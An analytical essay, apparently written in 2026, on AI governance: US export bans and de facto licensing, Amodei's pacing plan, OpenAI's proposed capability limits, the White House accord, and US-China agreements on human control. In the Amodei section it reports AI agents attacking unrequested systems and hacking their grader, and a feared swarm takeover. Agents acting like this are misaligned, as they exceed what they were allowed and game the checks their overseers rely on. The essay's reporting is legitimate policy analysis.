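The president could not have imposed a licence by this order anyway. As Just Security points out, he would have needed an existing statute or a new law, and the order relies on neither. Congress has, however, given the government broad powers over exports. The Commerce Department used them ten days later, on 12 June, to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Americans lost access too, probably because American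 export law can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export even inside the United States, and a company with millions of users cannot easily check everyone's nationality.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. It said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

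An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the outcome as licensing in practice. No law requires American AI companies to get permission before selling a model, as a licence would, but each company now knows that the Commerce Department can shut down a model after release. A company that wants to avoid this will hand over its model early and accept the government's conditions.

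Two think tanks that disagree about regulation in general both regard the arrangement as compulsory in practice. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary system of pre-approval. On the left, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A June newsletter from Axios describes a "shadow AI policy" made through separate interventions in particular companies.

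These measures fit the constraint claim poorly. The Trump administration had dropped Biden's reporting rule and promised to win the race, yet it imposed a stricter limit than any Biden had imposed. Losing nineteen days also matters when the best Chinese open model trails by about three months, although Anthropic could continue its research during the ban. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned at the time that such moves could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their own models. That is the usual argument from rivalry, and the government acted despite it.

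### State control for security

Unlike most safety rules, the June measures use classified tests. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

A race gives officials reasons to prefer this kind of control. A rival would learn from a published test which dangerous skills American officials look for, and officials can defend a ban on foreign users as keeping a weapon from an adversary. They also keep more freedom, because they can delay one model and approve another without explaining the difference.

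That freedom also means outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a grudge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gives a reason for suspicion. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over its attempt to keep safeguards on military uses of Claude, and had called the company a supply chain risk. Transformer doubted that the model seriously alarmed officials. It agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called this system arbitrary because officials acted after the release and without clear criteria.

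If the feud was the main motive, the episode is poor evidence about fear of China in either direction. But the feud would not explain the restrictions on OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the government. Concern about cybersecurity is the more likely cause. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in Cairo, attributes the policy change to worry that AI could turn targeted intrusions into automated attacks on thousands of systems at once. That worry is about foreign attackers as well as accidents, so a government can hold it and still want to race.

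Fear of a rival seems to make officials less willing to accept rules that outsiders can inspect and enforce, such as public reporting or state laws, and more willing to use their own discretionary powers. One administration's conduct over a few months is weak evidence for this, and the same officials might have preferred discretion even without a rival.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Company leaders began asking for limits in the summer. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Building these tools would require the labs to give up much less than slowing down would.

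In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

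His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles, presumably including antitrust law.
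- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving the evaluators access, whatever its competitors did. This is a real limit, because outsiders with that much access could embarrass the company or leak its methods. It does not slow development by itself, and the parts that would do so depend on others.

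They also depend on China. Amodei still thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so he wants the United States to keep limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against the distillation of American models. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let the United States keep its lead and its companies keep their commercial advantage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger. But a delay that long would make the lead difficult to keep, because Chinese models are measured at less than a year behind. If American labs took an extra year and Chinese labs kept to their present path, the Chinese labs would reach those levels first.

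Amodei's plan might work without Chinese agreement for three reasons. Chinese labs that learn from American models would slow down when progress on those models slowed, tighter chip limits would slow them further, and American labs have stronger models than they release. Nobody has measured whether these effects add up to a year. Without them, the plan needs China's agreement, which Amodei is seeking while calling for limits on its chips.

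Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees a contradiction in the essay, because if AI becomes powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, and may escape human control, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

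Bauschard's objection weakens the condition about China but not the case for slowing down. Amodei's defenders could answer that both dangers can be real, and that a country can lose a war to an AI-equipped enemy well before anyone loses control of AI.

### The replies, and who would gain

Amodei's competitors supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, a Polish television report, notes that none of the three addressed the demands about China. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

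Their agreement fits the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, in which competing firms may ask for common rules. They gave up little by agreeing in public. Altman gave up more with his promise about evaluators, which he made in response to a rival that had gone first. Amodei has long argued for this kind of imitation, which he calls a race to the top.

The Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper, read the essay as an attempt to protect American companies. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that would hold back China through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. The editorial is partly right, since Amodei did want to restrict China's access to chips. A slowdown combined with chip limits could also keep China permanently behind, which was its difficulty with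 the 1963 test ban. But the editorial does not show that his fear of losing control of AI was a pretence.

Some Americans suspected a commercial motive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the theory that the essay was marketing before Anthropic's public share sale, for which the company had already filed confidentially with regulators. He prefers to take Amodei at his word. He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier, which makes it easier for them to propose a slowdown.

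Established companies can gain from rules. A team of resident evaluators is a small expense for Anthropic and a large one for a start-up, and an agreed limit on speed would tend to preserve the order of the companies that agreed to it. But a limit on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up. Warning of danger is also an unlikely way to sell shares, and TVN24 reports that the shares of AI companies fell after the warnings. The suspicion of self-interest is strongest about the chip limits, which cost Anthropic nothing and hurt its Chinese competitors.

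In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into principles for American legislation. He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits that would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He reports that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Fear of China therefore limits how much restraint he will accept, but he supports far more restraint than the US government does.

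### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

In a post covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. They also retreated from OpenAI's goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

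A limit of this kind needs a measure that every lab can compute. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one small piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor on perplexity. If the agreed floor were 6, a lab whose next model reached 5.8 would have to show its safeguards first.

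Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so labs could respect the limit while their models became more dangerous.

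Both companies say they want limits, but they disagree about measurement. A similar dispute over seismographs delayed the nuclear test ban, though these companies have no treaty to sign. An index of many tests would cover more abilities than perplexity, but labs could train for the tests, and somebody would have to decide how to weight them. Neither company has accepted a limit that would hold back its next model if the other refused, so their proposals show only that they are willing to discuss a common limit.

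### What Trump refused and what he signed

Trump most clearly cited rivalry with China as a reason to refuse limits on AI. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that on 14 September he called efforts to make his government slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He added that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president. In his speech to the United Nations that month, he rejected global controls on AI.

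Two weeks after the refusal, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees the process.

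The accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor or standard testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage on turning the commitments into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists people who attended the meeting without signing, including the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir.

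At the same event Trump said that the race would have "a winner and a loser", and probably no second place. He evidently saw no conflict between such a race and a safety accord, because the accord slows nobody down. The audits are still a change from January 2025, when he treated even reporting requirements as a burden.

He has since sounded more open to rules, within limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. But at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he said "we have to watch it" and spoke of being careful. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that after the summit he told Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that might "destroy trillions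 of dollars of value".

That last reason is financial. The Guardian, quoted by TVN24, describes Trump as especially sensitive to the stock market, and AI companies make up a large part of it. A president who feared for share prices would resist a slowdown even if China had no AI industry. He might still talk about the race because it makes a better public argument. His statements alone do not show which motive came first.

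### The talks between Trump and Xi

Before Xi visited Washington in late September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

The visit still produced two agreements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House summary, which lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirms both in *Urgent* (2026), so the two governments at least describe the agreements in the same way.

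A channel for incidents is useful if an AI system escapes or attacks a foreign network by accident, because the victim might otherwise assume that the other government had ordered it. It does not show either side whether the other has slowed its research, which a country would need to know before slowing its own.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described this agreement as separate from the AI race, in which he said the United States must stay ahead.

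VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked the two sides to guard together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. This is close to Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

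Nobody has defined a "major" action or how much human involvement is required. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target has little involvement in the decision. The agreement also does not restrict what either army buys. On 30 September Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills on human responsibility for military AI have not passed.

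Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The Cold War rivals also kept competing, but their missile treaties had written texts, numerical limits and ways to verify compliance, which the 2026 agreements do not yet have.

### China's own rules

Chinese officials have also moved towards stricter rules, without waiting for American ones. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to retirement, according to the ifeng news report *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The announcement included no legal text, so it is not yet clear what companies will have to do.

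The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It contains a warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Officials read Qiushi as a guide to what the leadership will tolerate, so the essay makes it safer for Chinese researchers to argue for limits, though it is not law.

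These steps are evidence against a simple constraint claim, because China trails in AI and its leaders have said they fear technological dependence. China already had compulsory security assessments when the United States had nothing similar. But Chinese rules also help the party keep power. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that hostile forces were using AI for propaganda against China and threatening its political system, and he named Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model as weapons. A government that thinks this way will want strict control of AI whether or not it is in a race.

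Beijing also has an interest in calling for joint governance, since more cooperation could mean fewer limits on chips. The promised legislation will be a better test than the speeches. If it makes Chinese labs delay their strongest models for safety reasons unrelated to political content, a country that is behind will have accepted a burdensome limit without waiting for the leader.
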